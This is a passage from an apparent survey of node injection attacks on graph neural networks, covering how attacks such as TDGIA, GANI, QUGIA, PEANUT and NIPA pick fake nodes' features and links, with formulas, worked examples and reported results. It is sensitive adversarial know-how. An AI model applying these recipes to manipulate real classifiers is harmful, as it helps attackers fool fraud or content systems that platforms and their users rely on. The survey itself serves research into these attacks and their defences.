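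G-NIA was trained on 64% of the nodes, tuned on 16% and tested on the remaining 20%. With one injected node and one link, it raised the misclassification rate of a GCN from 8.15% to 99.90% on Reddit and from 21.01% to 98.76% on ogbn-products. In a black-box test, the generator was trained against a GCN and then used on two other designs: GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and APPNP, which spreads predictions over many links. The misclassification rates were between 94.60% and 99.85% on Reddit and ogbn-products. On Citeseer, which has binary features, they were only 36.49% for GAT and 28.91% for APPNP, up from about 20% without an attack.

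The Reddit result probably depends on how Tao and colleagues prepared the graph. Nodes in the full graph have an average of about 100 links. They drew 12,000 nodes at random and kept the largest connected component, which left 10,004 nodes with an average of 3.7 links. Targets with so few neighbours are easier to get misclassified, so an attack that injects one node with one link would very likely do worse on the full graph.

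G-NIA took 0.00253 seconds per attack on Reddit, nearly 500 times faster than OPTI. On the whole test set, G-NIA took 5 seconds and OPTI took 2,333. OPTI's total is only 39 minutes for about 2,000 targets, though Tao and colleagues call it unbearable. Their comparison also excludes the generator's training time, which can involve up to 2,000 passes over the training nodes. G-NIA is therefore worth training for an attacker with many targets on the same graph, provided that new targets resemble the old ones. Tao and colleagues did not test it on defended models.

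### Binary features

Gradients work poorly for binary features, which must be either 0 or 1. If gradient descent raises a feature from 0 to 0.1, rounding returns it to 0. The attacker also cannot include the rounding in the gradient calculation, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. And a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which in a nonlinear model may differ from the effect of changing the feature from 0 to 1.

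The greedy method of Wang and colleagues avoids the rounding problem, but it takes one round of calculation per feature, and the attacker never reconsiders an earlier choice. The Gumbel relaxation lets the attacker optimise all the features together by replacing the hard choice between 0 and 1 during training with a soft one that has useful gradients.

For $n$ features with scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the relaxation draws a random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1 for each feature, computes the noise $G_i = -\ln(-\ln U_i)$, and forms the soft choice

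$$q_i = \frac{\exp\left((z_i + \epsilon G_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left((z_j + \epsilon G_j)/\tau\right)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the result is to a hard choice, and $\epsilon$ controls the amount of noise. With $\epsilon = 1$, feature $i$ has the largest noisy score with the same probability that an ordinary softmax of the scores would give it. The noise thus lets the attacker occasionally try features with lower scores and find out whether they work. Tao and colleagues reduce $\epsilon$ as training proceeds. To select $k$ features, they repeat the choice $k$ times, excluding each feature once it has been chosen, and add up the results.

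For example, an attacker may switch on two of three features, whose scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. If the noise is −0.48, 1.03 and 0.37, the noisy scores are 1.52, 2.53 and 0.87. With $\tau = 0.5$, the first round gives (0.11, 0.86, 0.03), so the second feature is selected, although the first had the highest original score. The second round excludes the selected feature and, with the same noise, gives 0.79 for the first feature and 0.21 for the third. The two rounds sum to (0.90, 0.86, 0.25), whose entries add up to the budget of two, allowing for rounding. The surrogate uses this soft vector during training, and the attacker rounds it to (1, 1, 0) for the actual attack.

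A lower temperature would bring the soft vector closer to the real one but weaken the gradients. At $\tau = 0.1$, the second feature's share in the first round is 0.99996, and its derivative with respect to its own score is about 600 times smaller than at $\tau = 0.5$. A higher temperature would move the soft vector further from the real one, so the attacker would optimise a node with many half-present words, which no real document could have.

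Straight-through rounding removes the mismatch between training and attack. The attacker stores soft values but rounds them before each run of the surrogate, so the loss is always computed for a node that could exist. When calculating gradients, the attacker ignores the rounding and applies the gradient for the rounded vector directly to the stored values.

In the example, the surrogate now receives (1, 1, 0). Suppose the gradient of the loss is (−0.2, 0.3, −0.6), so the second feature hurts the attack and the third would help it. A step of size 0.5 changes the stored values from (0.90, 0.86, 0.25) to (1.00, 0.71, 0.55). The first and second values are still the two largest, so the rounded vector does not change. If the gradient stays the same, the next step gives (1.00, 0.56, 0.85) after clipping, and the rounded vector becomes (1, 0, 1). Small changes accumulate in the stored values until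 they are large enough to swap a feature.

The calculation is still approximate because it uses a slope to predict the effect of a complete switch. The stored values can alternate between two vectors without settling on the better one. G-NIA does not use the straight-through method and makes its features fully binary only at test time. This difference between training and testing may contribute to its weaker results on Citeseer, though Tao and colleagues attribute them to the small feature budget.

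### Optimising with queries alone

An attacker without a surrogate can estimate the effect of a feature by changing it and querying the victim model for new prediction scores. This is called zeroth-order optimisation because it uses only the values of the loss, not its derivatives. It suits binary features well because it measures the effect of the complete switch, so it needs no relaxation or rounding. For example, if the correct label has a probability of 0.70, and switching on each of three features separately changes it to 0.66, 0.71 and 0.58, the attacker keeps the third feature.

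The difficulty is the number of queries. Testing every feature of one injected node in Citeseer takes 3,703 queries. Because the features interact, an attacker who wants 32 of them may repeat the test after each choice, which brings the total to nearly 120,000.

For continuous features, the attacker can change all of them at once in random directions $u_1, \dots, u_q$ and estimate the gradient as

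$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\delta q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\left[\mathcal{L}(x + \delta u_i) - \mathcal{L}(x - \delta u_i)\right]u_i.$$

Here $\delta$ is a small step, and the estimate takes $2q$ queries. The estimate points in a direction that raises the loss, so the attacker moves in the opposite direction. More queries make the estimate less noisy, but they also make the attack slower and easier to notice. If the victim model returns only a label, most small changes have no visible effect, so both approaches get little information from each query.

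ClusterAttack, a 2022 method that Zhu and colleagues use for comparison, searches for binary features with zeroth-order optimisation and for continuous ones with natural evolution strategies, which rely on random changes. In their tests, it lowered average accuracy on Cora only from 83.41% to 81.49%. However, the attacks in those tests ran against a surrogate GCN before being applied to the victim models, so ClusterAttack lost its main advantage, which is measuring the victim model directly. GZOO, which Yu and colleagues published in 2025, also optimises injected nodes through queries alone.

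### The label-propagation attack

LPGIA, the attack that Zhu and colleagues propose, calculates the features directly from the surrogate's weights, without gradient descent. It builds on label propagation, an older way of classifying nodes in which each node repeatedly mixes its label probabilities with those of its neighbours:

$$Z^{(t+1)} = \alpha\, D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2} Z^{(t)} + (1 - \alpha) Z^{(0)}.$$

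$Z^{(0)}$ contains the surrogate's predictions, $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, and $\alpha$ is 0.9. A graph neural network behaves roughly as if it first predicted labels from features and then spread them in this way. An injected node that strongly resembles one class should therefore spread that class to its neighbours.

For each real node, the attacker wants the model to predict the label that is second most likely after smoothing, since this takes the smallest change. Neighbours often have the same desired label. With a GCN as surrogate, an average of 69% of a node's neighbours share its desired label in Cora, and 81% in Pubmed. Moving one node towards its desired label can therefore help to move its neighbours towards theirs.

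The attack picks neighbours for the injected node by a score with two parts. Suppose node $i$ has $d_i$ neighbours, of which $a_i$ have the same predicted label as $i$ itself. One more neighbour with a different label lowers their share from $a_i/d_i$ to $a_i/(d_i+1)$, a drop of

$$\frac{a_i}{d_i(d_i+1)}.$$

In one part of the score, a node with two neighbours, both of its own class, gets 0.33, while one with ten such neighbours gets 0.09. The other part is the share of neighbours with the same desired label as $i$, minus the share that already has this label. The attacker averages the two parts and links each injected node to several high-scoring nodes with a common desired label $c$. The attacker adds these nodes one by one, favouring those for which $c$ already has a fairly high probability, because the injected node also takes on its neighbours' labels and passes them on.

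It then chooses the features that most strongly indicate $c$. For each feature $k$, Zhu and colleagues take the typical value $\bar{x}_k$, which is the average of its non-zero values among nodes of class $c$, and compute

$$s_k = \left(\overline{W}_{k,c} - \overline{W}_{k,c'}\right)\bar{x}_k.$$

$\overline{W}$ is the product of the surrogate's weight matrices, averaged over 20 training runs to reduce chance differences, and $c'$ is the strongest competing label among the chosen neighbours. If real nodes have $b$ non-zero features on average, the attack selects $b$ features at random from the $2b$ highest-scoring ones and gives each its typical value. The random selection makes the injected nodes differ from one another but weakens the attack somewhat. With binary data, the typical value is always 1, so the Gumbel relaxation is unnecessary.

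With 5% more nodes, LPGIA lowered the average accuracy of five victim models from 83.41% to 75.06% on Cora, from 72.96% to 67.04% on Citeseer and from 85.73% to 75.85% on Pubmed. On Cora, GNNGuard, a homophily defender, was 74.55% accurate under the attack, no better than an ordinary GCN at 75.35%. A version of G-NIA that attacked random targets lowered the Cora average only to 81.41%, a smaller drop than LPGIA achieved with copied features. This doesn't contradict the results of Tao and colleagues, because they counted only the nodes they attacked, while Zhu and colleagues counted all the test nodes. Zhu and colleagues' budget also allowed only about four links per injected node, so the injected nodes could link directly to only about a fifth of the graph.

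The main weakness of LPGIA is that it assumes a fixed, linear relation between features and labels. Retraining can change that relation, and in a poisoning attack average accuracy on Cora was 76.87%, slightly higher than in the evasion attack. The formula for typical values also uses absolute values, so taken literally it never produces a negative feature. This rules out many values an attacker would want on ogbn-arxiv, where real features can be negative.

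### Comparing feature budgets

The success rates above also depend on which feature values each paper allows. Chen, Yang and colleagues allow the full range of the data, Zou and colleagues use narrower limits on ogbn-arxiv, and Zhu and colleagues limit continuous features at the 99th percentile of the non-zero values.

The linear model from the previous section gives an estimate of the effect on an attack. If the positive and negative weight differences sum to zero, the strongest score an injected node can have is proportional to the width of the feature range. For example, if features may go from −1 to 1 and $nm$ is 2.9 times the strongest score for that range, flipping a target node in ogbn-arxiv takes three injected nodes.

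| Limit | Range on ogbn-arxiv | Injected nodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest value in the data | −1.39 to 1.64 | 2 |
| Fixed range | −1 to 1 | 3 |
| 99th percentile | −0.48 to 0.80 | 5 |

An attack could therefore look more than twice as efficient as another only because its range was wider. A single limit for all features can also be far too loose. In the raw Reddit data, two of the 602 features are whole numbers from 1 to 22,737, while the rest are small decimals. Zou and colleagues rescaled these two features before setting their limits of −0.25 and 0.25. If they had used the largest raw value as the limit for every feature, an injected node could have had the value 22,737 for all 602.

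Studies also differ in how many ones they allow in binary features. Tao and colleagues tested OPTI on Citeseer with two limits. The misclassification rate was 94.98% when the injected node could have as many ones as the real document with the most, and 86.97% when it could have only the average number. Zhu and colleagues also use the average, so the lower figure is the fairer comparison with their results.

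## Choosing neighbours by scoring and search

An attacker who can compute features still has to decide which real nodes each injected node will link to. In Cora, an injected node with three links can have any three of the 2,708 documents as neighbours, which gives

$$\binom{2708}{3} = \frac{2708 \times 2707 \times 2706}{6} = 3{,}306{,}080{,}756$$

possible link sets. Testing them all would take 38 days at one millisecond per set. On the KDD Cup graph, an injected node may link to 100 of the 50,000 target nodes, and the number of possible sets has 312 digits.

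The effect of each link also depends on the others, because an injected node passes information between its neighbours and, in a GCN, each extra link lowers the weight of the others. The three neighbours that work best individually are therefore not always the best set of three.

Attackers have several ways to avoid testing every possible set of neighbours. They can give each node a score and link to the highest-scoring nodes, which takes 2,708 calculations in Cora. They can add one link at a time and test every remaining node at each step, which takes 8,121 tests for three links. They can also limit the candidates. If the injected node must link to the target and to two of the target's four neighbours, only six sets are left. Genetic algorithms and similar searches test a few thousand sets and keep improving the best ones. None of these methods is guaranteed to find the most harmful set.

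### Random and degree-proportional attachment

Random attachment needs only a list of nodes, not a model or queries. On the KDD Cup graph, a link to a random node would reach a target only 7.6% of the time, so attackers choose randomly from the target nodes instead. According to Zou and colleagues, most competitors used a version of this method that gives every target the same number of links.

With degree-proportional attachment, an injected node links to node $i$ with probability

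$$P(i) = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of links that $i$ already has. The rule comes from the Barabási–Albert model of network growth, in which well-connected nodes attract more new links. Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *GANI*, used it to give injected nodes their first neighbours when they adapted two graph modification attacks to node injection.

Choosing neighbours in proportion to their degree imitates natural growth, but it is a poor way to change predictions. A node with 50 links is 50 times as likely to get a new one as a node with a single link, although a new link changes the average over its neighbours much less. Kohli and Sikdar compared links weighted by degree with randomly weighted links, adding 5% more nodes to Cora. The degree-based links lowered accuracy by 10.63 points and the random ones by 33.32. Both drops are larger than ordinary links would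 produce, because the test allowed fractional link weights.

### TDGIA's vulnerability score

TDGIA does the opposite and favours target nodes with few links. Zou and colleagues derive its score from the effect of an injected node on a single layer. If $w_u$ is the weight that target $v$ gives to neighbour $u$, and $h_u$ is that neighbour's vector, injection changes the weighted sum by

$$\Delta f_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \Delta w_u\, h_u + \sum_{u \in I(v)} w_u\, h_u.$$

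Here $N(v)$ contains the real neighbours, whose weights change slightly, and $I(v)$ contains the injected ones. TDGIA chooses links before features, so the attacker doesn't yet know the injected vectors and can only look for targets where a new neighbour will have a large weight.

The weight depends on the victim model. A GCN uses $1/\sqrt{\deg(u)\deg(v)}$, and a model that takes a plain average uses $1/\deg(v)$. Since the attacker doesn't know which applies, TDGIA combines them:

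$$\lambda_v = \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{d \cdot \deg(v)}} + \frac{0.1}{\deg(v)},$$

where $d$ is the link limit for an injected node. With a limit of 100, a target with one link scores 0.190, a target with four links scores 0.070, and a target with 25 links scores 0.022.

Zou and colleagues extend the argument to several layers by assuming that the weights change very little. This assumption is least accurate for the nodes the score favours. In a model that averages over neighbours, for example, a target with one existing neighbour gives half its weight to the new one.

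TDGIA then adjusts the score using $p_v$, the surrogate model's probability for the target's recorded label:

$$\mu_v = (0.33\,p_v + 0.67)\,\lambda_v.$$

This adjustment lowers the score of targets that the surrogate already misclassifies, so the attacker wastes fewer links on them. But it also ranks a target with a probability of 0.95 above an equally connected one with 0.5, although the second is much easier to flip. The factor only varies between 0.67 and 1, so the effect is small and degree mostly determines the ranking.

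The attack injects its nodes in five batches. For each batch, it computes the scores, links the new nodes to the highest-scoring targets and optimises their features. Before the next batch, it recalculates the surrogate's probabilities on the enlarged graph, so it can link later nodes to targets that earlier ones failed to get misclassified. The attack needs a surrogate but no queries to the victim model.

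On KDD Cup, Zou and colleagues injected 500 nodes with at most 88 links each. The competition allowed 100 links, but most of the submitted defences removed nodes with close to that number. Each batch of 100 nodes could reach 8,800 targets. TDGIA lowered the weighted accuracy of the twelve best defences by 8.08 points, to 60.49%, while the best competition entry lowered it by 3.70 points. Choosing links by TDGIA's rule, rather than randomly or evenly, accounted for almost half of TDGIA's drop.

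The comparison somewhat favours TDGIA, because Zou and colleagues knew about the degree filter and chose a limit to avoid it, while the competitors had to submit their attacks without knowing the defences. However, TDGIA also did well on graphs outside the competition. Against seven models on ogbn-arxiv, it lowered weighted accuracy by 12.81 points, while random links with gradient-based features lowered it by 2.72. On Reddit, the drops were 7.48 and 1.82 points.

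### AFGSM's linear shortcut

TDGIA's idea of adding nodes in sequence comes from AFGSM, the approximate fast gradient sign method. Jihong Wang, Minnan Luo and colleagues published AFGSM in 2020 as a poisoning attack on individual target nodes. It replaces the GCN with a linear model, $\hat{A}^2 X W$, so that the attacker can calculate good links and features directly.

Suppose the attacker wants target $t$ to get the wrong label $k$ instead of its label $y$. As in the linear model described earlier, every node $j$ then has a single score $s_j = X_j w$, where $w = W_k - W_y$ is the difference between the two labels' weights. The model adds up these scores, weighting each by the two-step paths that join $j$ to the target. If an injected node $u$ links to both $t$ and $j$, it creates a new path that contributes

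$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_t d_u}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_j}}\; s_j = \frac{s_j}{d_u \sqrt{d_t d_j}},$$

where the degrees include the new links and each node's link to itself. The values of $d_t$ and $d_u$ are the same for every candidate, so the attacker can sort the nodes by $s_j/\sqrt{d_j}$ and link to the highest. A node with a score of 2 and a degree of 2 gets 1.41, which puts it above a node with a score of 4 and a degree of 16, which gets 1.00. Candidates that already link to the target are worth a little more, because they give the injected node's features a second route to it.

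The features are even simpler to choose, because the injected node's own score, $x_u w$, is multiplied by a positive path weight whichever links the attacker picks. With binary features, the attacker switches on those with the largest positive entries in $w$ until the budget runs out. The attacker therefore sorts two lists instead of running billions of tests. The calculation is approximate because it ignores the ReLU step and the weight that existing links lose when degrees rise.

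This attack needs a surrogate model to supply $W$. It works less well when thousands of targets share the injected nodes, because each target may need different features and neighbours. When Zou and colleagues adapted AFGSM to evasion attacks on many targets, it lowered weighted accuracy by only 0.30 points more than random links did on KDD Cup, and by 1.66 points more on ogbn-arxiv. We can infer little from these results about how well AFGSM performs its original task, attacking one node at a time.

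### GANI's genetic search

GANI, the attack that Fang and colleagues propose, tests complete link sets on a surrogate model. It is a poisoning attack on overall accuracy, and the surrogate is a linear version of a GCN known as SGC. For each injected node, the attack works as follows:

1. Copy the degree of a random real node, up to twice the average degree, as the number of links.
2. Choose a class at random and give the injected node that class's most common features.
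3. Test every real node outside the class as a single neighbour, and keep the better half as candidates.
4. Form 40 random link sets from the candidates.
5. Exchange links between sets, replace some links at random, and count how many test nodes the surrogate misclassifies with each new set.
6. Keep mostly the better sets and repeat step 5, for 100 rounds in total.

Many sets of neighbours produce the same number of errors, because one injected node changes few predictions. GANI breaks these ties by choosing the set that most reduces the share of same-label neighbours around the nodes the injected node links to.

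GANI's search tests about 4,000 link sets per injected node. Fang and colleagues used the largest connected part of Cora, which has 2,485 nodes, so injecting 5% more nodes takes about 500,000 tests. By default, GANI uses labels predicted by the surrogate model.

Fang and colleagues replaced GANI's links and features with random ones in turn. They also tested TDGIA's links with features copied from random real nodes. The table shows the accuracy of a GCN retrained on each graph with 5% more nodes injected. Cora-ML is another version of Cora, with continuous features.

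| Links | Features | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 83.60% | 72.87% | 85.36% | 86.49% |
| Random | Random | 83.03% | 72.50% | 85.00% | 86.48% |
| Random | GANI | 83.00% | 72.29% | 84.94% | 86.25% |
| TDGIA | Copied | 82.66% | 71.74% | 84.22% | 85.68% |
| Genetic search | Random | 79.46% | 70.66% | 81.48% | 83.56% |
| Genetic search | GANI | 77.25% | 70.27% | 80.82% | 83.92% |

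Almost all of GANI's damage came from its links, whereas Tao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found that features mattered more. The difference probably lies in the quality of the features. GANI gives its nodes ordinary words from a random class, which do little harm unless the nodes are linked to the right neighbours. Features optimised against a surrogate model do harm almost wherever the nodes are attached, so replacing them with random ones weakens the attack more.

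Whether a score or a search works better may depend partly on the fake nodes' features. With copied features, GANI's genetic search lowered accuracy by one to three points more than TDGIA's score did. TDGIA chooses targets that give a new neighbour a large weight, but this is of little use if the features are harmless. GANI fixes the features first and can test which links suit them. The setting also favoured GANI, because TDGIA was designed for evasion and Fang and colleagues retrained the GCN after the attack.

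When the attacker optimises the features afterwards, the score does about as well as a search that takes more computation. Kohli and Sikdar compared TDGIA with AGIA, an attack by Chen and colleagues that also uses a surrogate's gradients to choose links. With 5% more nodes, TDGIA lowered the accuracy of an SGC model by 16.03 points on Cora, 9.58 on Citeseer and 5.47 on Pubmed. AGIA lowered it by 16.77, 10.11 and 5.39.

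The size of the graph also matters. Using GANI to place 500 nodes in the KDD Cup graph would take about two million tests, while TDGIA runs its surrogate 10,000 times. Scoring can also reproduce some of the results of a search. Fang and colleagues observed that GANI tended to link to nodes with few links, which TDGIA's rule also favours.

GANI's search was more effective with better labels. When Fang and colleagues gave it the true labels, which attackers usually lack, the GCN's accuracy fell to 74.92% on Cora and 80.98% on Pubmed.

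### Grouping targets with ClusterAttack

ClusterAttack, which Zhengyi Wang and colleagues presented at IJCAI 2022, queries the victim model for prediction scores. It suits an attacker who has a fixed list of targets and fewer injected nodes than targets, so some targets must share a node. There are $10^{100}$ ways to assign each of 100 targets to one of ten injected nodes.

Sharing an injected node among several targets works best if the same features harm all of them. The attack first estimates which features would do most harm to each target if it had an injected node to itself. It then groups targets with similar harmful features and links one injected node to each group. This turns the choice of links into a clustering problem, which existing methods can solve quickly. The attacker needs no surrogate model, but must query the victim model for every target before grouping them.

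ClusterAttack is not designed to make the injected nodes similar to their neighbours. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* that homophily defenders can therefore still stop it.

### Searching with labels alone

An attacker who sees only the labels a model outputs can still measure how much the links must change before the label changes. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2022) built an attack on this idea in *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Network*, a class project at the University of California, Los Angeles. The attack targets graph classification, in which a model gives one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule.

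The attack assigns a number to each possible link of the injected nodes and changes the link if the number is at least 0.5. The numbers are a direction vector multiplied by a distance $\lambda$, which the attacker gradually increases. For example, take three possible links and the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). At $\lambda = 0.7$, the numbers are (0.56, 0.42, 0), so only the first link changes. At $\lambda = 0.9$, they are (0.72, 0.54, 0), so the second changes as well. If the label changes only when both links do, the smallest distance that changes the label is $0.5/0.6 \approx 0.83$.

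The attacker finds this distance by binary search, with one query per step. The distance, unlike the label, responds to small changes in the direction, so the attacker can estimate a gradient from it and search for a direction that changes fewer links.

Zhou and colleagues attacked a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them. They limited the number of injected nodes to 10% or 15% of the number in each graph, and started by linking them either to random nodes or to the node with the highest degree. The table gives the share of correctly classified graphs whose predicted label changed after the attack.

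| Dataset | Random start, 10% | Highest-degree start, 10% | Random start, 15% | Highest-degree start, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-DEL (objects, 100 classes) | 48.68% | 50.35% | 61.46% | 63.89% |
| IMDB-BINARY (social networks) | 27.63% | 27.63% | 51.32% | 53.95% |
| NCI1 (chemical compounds) | 41.04% | 47.43% | 54.40% | 63.19% |

Here, linking to well-connected nodes helped slightly, whereas TDGIA favours nodes with few links. The difference arises because the target here is the whole graph, and a well-connected node spreads the injected features to more of it.

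The starting links alone often changed the label. On IMDB-BINARY with a 10% budget and the highest-degree start, they accounted for 14 of the 21 successes, and the search added only seven. On NCI1, with the same budget and start, the attack flipped 128 links on average, although the average graph has only 32. In a separate test on COIL-DEL with specially chosen features, the attack needed between 544 and 823 queries per graph. These figures do not show how well the method would work for node classification, where the attacker may have thousands of possible neighbours to search.

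### QUGIA and the target's own neighbours

QUGIA, an evasion attack by Liu and colleagues, simplifies the choice of neighbours by linking each injected node only to one target and a random selection of that target's neighbours that are also test nodes. It starts with the targets that have the most such neighbours, because a single injected node might then flip several predictions. TDGIA would rank many of these well-connected targets low.

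This rule needs no search, so QUGIA can use its queries on features. It starts with a copy of the target's features and changes a fixed number $K$ of them. It sets each of these to the minimum of the permitted range if its value is above the middle, and to the maximum otherwise. With binary data, this flips each changed value between 0 and 1. Because the injected node starts as a copy and $K$ is limited, it stays fairly similar to the target and probably to the target's neighbours.

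The attack uses a Bayesian method to choose which features to change. At the start, every feature is equally likely to be selected. At each step, the attacker keeps some of the current changes, tries some new ones and queries the victim model for its prediction scores. If the loss falls, the new combination replaces the old one. The attacker also updates the probabilities so that features that seem important are selected more often. The share of new features shrinks over time, and the search gradually settles on combinations that work.

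The published update formula appears to contain an error. It gives a newly changed feature more credit when the loss does not fall, which would favour unhelpful changes. The intended rule presumably gives a feature more credit when changing it lowers the loss, or when removing it weakens the attack.

Liu and colleagues injected up to 5% more nodes, each with no more links than the graph's average degree. They compared QUGIA with attacks that used a surrogate of the same design as the victim model, and with G2A2C, which uses reinforcement learning to learn from queries. The table shows the results at 5%, averaged over three undefended models and three defended ones. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

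| Attack | Cora, undefended | Cora, defended | ogbn-arxiv, undefended | ogbn-arxiv, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 0.899 | 0.984 | 0.900 | 0.989 |
| AGIA | 0.920 | 0.981 | 0.881 | 0.990 |
| G2A2C | 0.953 | 0.982 | 0.903 | 0.873 |
| QUGIA | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.765 |

These values, which Liu and colleagues call accuracy, must be relative to the predictions before the attack, because TDGIA's value on Cora with 1% more nodes is 0.988, and ordinary models never reach 98.8% accuracy on that graph. A value of 0.815 therefore probably means that the models kept 81.5% of their correct predictions.

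QUGIA was the strongest attack in all these tests, and the defences hardly weakened it. But it could query the victim model directly, while TDGIA and AGIA relied on surrogate models. The results also combine the effects of links and features, so they do not show that linking to the target's neighbours is better than linking to nodes with few links.

The number of queries could be a practical obstacle. If the attacker tested 100 feature combinations per injected node, adding 5% more nodes to Cora would take about 13,500 queries. QUGIA also stops attacking a target once the model's predicted labels are wrong, which assumes that the attacker knows the correct ones.

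### PEANUT's eigenvector

PEANUT, Kohli and Sikdar's evasion attack, needs only one query and trains no model. The query must return every node's output scores, which the attacker collects in a matrix $Z$. By default, the injected nodes have no features and only relay those of real nodes.

In the simplified GCN described earlier, injected nodes with link weights $S_v$ change the outputs by $S_v S_v^{\top} X\Theta$. The attacker does not know $X\Theta$ and uses $Z$ in its place. Suppose every injected node has the same pattern of links, so that $S_v = \Delta\, u v^{\top}$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1 and $\Delta$ sets the overall strength. The squared size of the estimated change is then

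$$\left\lVert \Delta^2 u u^{\top} Z \right\rVert^2 = \Delta^4\, u^{\top} Z Z^{\top} u.$$

This is largest when $u$ is the dominant eigenvector of $ZZ^{\top}$, the direction in which the nodes' outputs have the most in common. Kohli and Sikdar prove that no other set of link weights with the same total squared weight does better. The attacker therefore computes this eigenvector, reverses its sign if most entries are negative, sets the remaining negative entries to zero and uses the result as link weights.

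A large change in the outputs doesn't always change the predicted label. Kohli and Sikdar acknowledge that the prediction stays the same if the correct label's score rises most. In practice, the attack tends to push all nodes towards the same output. In one test, where the attacker could add links directly to the normalised matrix $\hat{A}$, two injected nodes lowered the accuracy of an SGC model on Cora from 86.90% to 27.70%. The F1 score, averaged over the seven classes, fell to 6.20%. A model that gave every node the same label would have the same F1 score at that accuracy.

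The next table shows how many points of accuracy the same model lost when the attacker could only add to the ordinary adjacency matrix. ATDGIA is Chen and colleagues' variant of TDGIA.

| Attack | Cora, 1% more nodes | Cora, 5% | Citeseer, 5% | Pubmed, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 1.45 | 16.03 | 9.58 | 5.47 |
| ATDGIA | 2.23 | 28.30 | 10.29 | 11.44 |
| Random link weights | 0.92 | 33.32 | 6.37 | 29.39 |
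| PEANUT | 0.73 | 41.58 | 8.88 | 35.54 |

PEANUT did best on Cora and Pubmed with 5% more nodes, but it was the weakest of the four on Cora with 1% more. Random weights did almost as well at 5%, so much of PEANUT's strength must come from the fractional weights rather than the eigenvector.

This is because the budget limits the sum of the squared link weights, so many weak links use little of it. On Cora with 135 injected nodes, the limit is 625, which would allow 625 ordinary links with a weight of 1. An attacker who spread it evenly could link every injected node to all 2,708 real nodes with a weight of 0.041. The total weight would be about 15,100, or 24 times that of the ordinary links. Each real node would gain 5.6 in link weight, more than the 4.9 that the average node had before. PEANUT's weights are less even, but the budget also lets them add up to more than the weight of the ordinary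 links.

The attack's effect also depends on how the victim model combines neighbours. When the attack added 5% more nodes to Cora, it lowered the accuracy of a GIN by 50.25 points but that of GraphSAGE by only 3.11. GraphSAGE divides by the total link weight, which limits the effect of many weak links. When Kohli and Sikdar changed the GIN to average in the same way, the attack lowered its accuracy by only 4.70 points. However, injected nodes with random positive features lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy by 54.52 points.

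Fractional links make sense in a road network, where weights can represent distances, but a friendship or citation normally either exists or doesn't. A platform that accepts only whole links would block the weighted attack. Kohli and Sikdar also describe a version with whole links, which keeps only the largest weights for each injected node. But because all injected nodes have the same pattern of weights, they would all link to the same few real nodes.

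## Choosing neighbours with a Markov decision process and Q-learning

TDGIA's score and GANI's genetic search follow rules that their designers wrote in advance. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent finds its own rule by trial and error. It runs the whole attack many times against a simulated model and gradually learns to choose the links that did harm. NIPA, the poisoning attack by Sun and colleagues, works this way. Their 2019 preprint and the published version, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Node Injections* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020), give the same accuracy figures but compute the reward differently.

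### The parts of the decision process

A Markov decision process describes a series of choices in which each choice changes the situation for the next. NIPA adds one link per step.

| Part | General meaning | In NIPA |
|---|---|---|
| State $s_t$ | The situation at step $t$ | The current graph and the labels of the injected nodes |
| Action $a_t$ | The choice made at step $t$ | Link an injected node to any other node and set the injected node's label |
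| Transition | How an action changes the state | The graph gains the link and the injected node gets the label |
| Reward $r_t$ | The immediate benefit of the action | +1 if a surrogate model becomes less accurate, −1 otherwise |
| Discount $\gamma$ | How much a reward counts if it comes one step later | 0.9 |
| Horizon $T$ | The number of steps | The link budget |

All the injected nodes are in the graph from the start, but without links, so only the links and labels change. The transitions are deterministic because choosing a link always adds it.

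The agent looks for a policy that maximizes the total discounted reward, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. If the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.35 of its value and one 50 steps away for 0.005. Sun and colleagues set the link budget so that injected nodes have as many links on average as real ones. On Cora-ML, where real nodes average 5.68 links, 28 injected nodes get about 159. With a discount of 0.9, an agent choosing the first link therefore gives almost no weight to the rewards from the last hundred.

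Discounting later rewards is an odd choice for an attacker who cares only about the final graph. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, set the discount to 1. Their attack, RL-S2V, changes links between existing nodes, and NIPA was modelled on it. RL-S2V rewards the agent only at the last step, with 1 if the target node is misclassified and −1 if it is not. Sun and colleagues decided against rewarding only the last step because their sequences are long and an attack on a whole graph has no single moment of success.

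### When the Markov property holds

The process is Markov if the current state and action are enough to predict what happens next, so that knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots) = \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) requires the same of the expected reward. If either condition fails, a policy based only on the current state may not be the best.

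Both conditions hold for link injection when the state is the complete graph with its features and labels. The next graph is the current one plus a link, and the order in which the agent added the earlier links makes no difference. A surrogate model trained on the graph doesn't depend on that order either, as long as it starts afresh each time. The agent can even tell how many steps remain by counting the injected links. (Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same graph can give slightly different accuracies. If the reward compares each new accuracy with the one measured a step earlier, that earlier figure strictly belongs in the state too.)

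A neural network needs the graph in a more compact form. NIPA gives every node a vector computed from its features and its neighbours' vectors, using a method called structure2vec, and describes the graph by the average

$$e(G'_t) = \frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{i \in V'} e(v_i),$$

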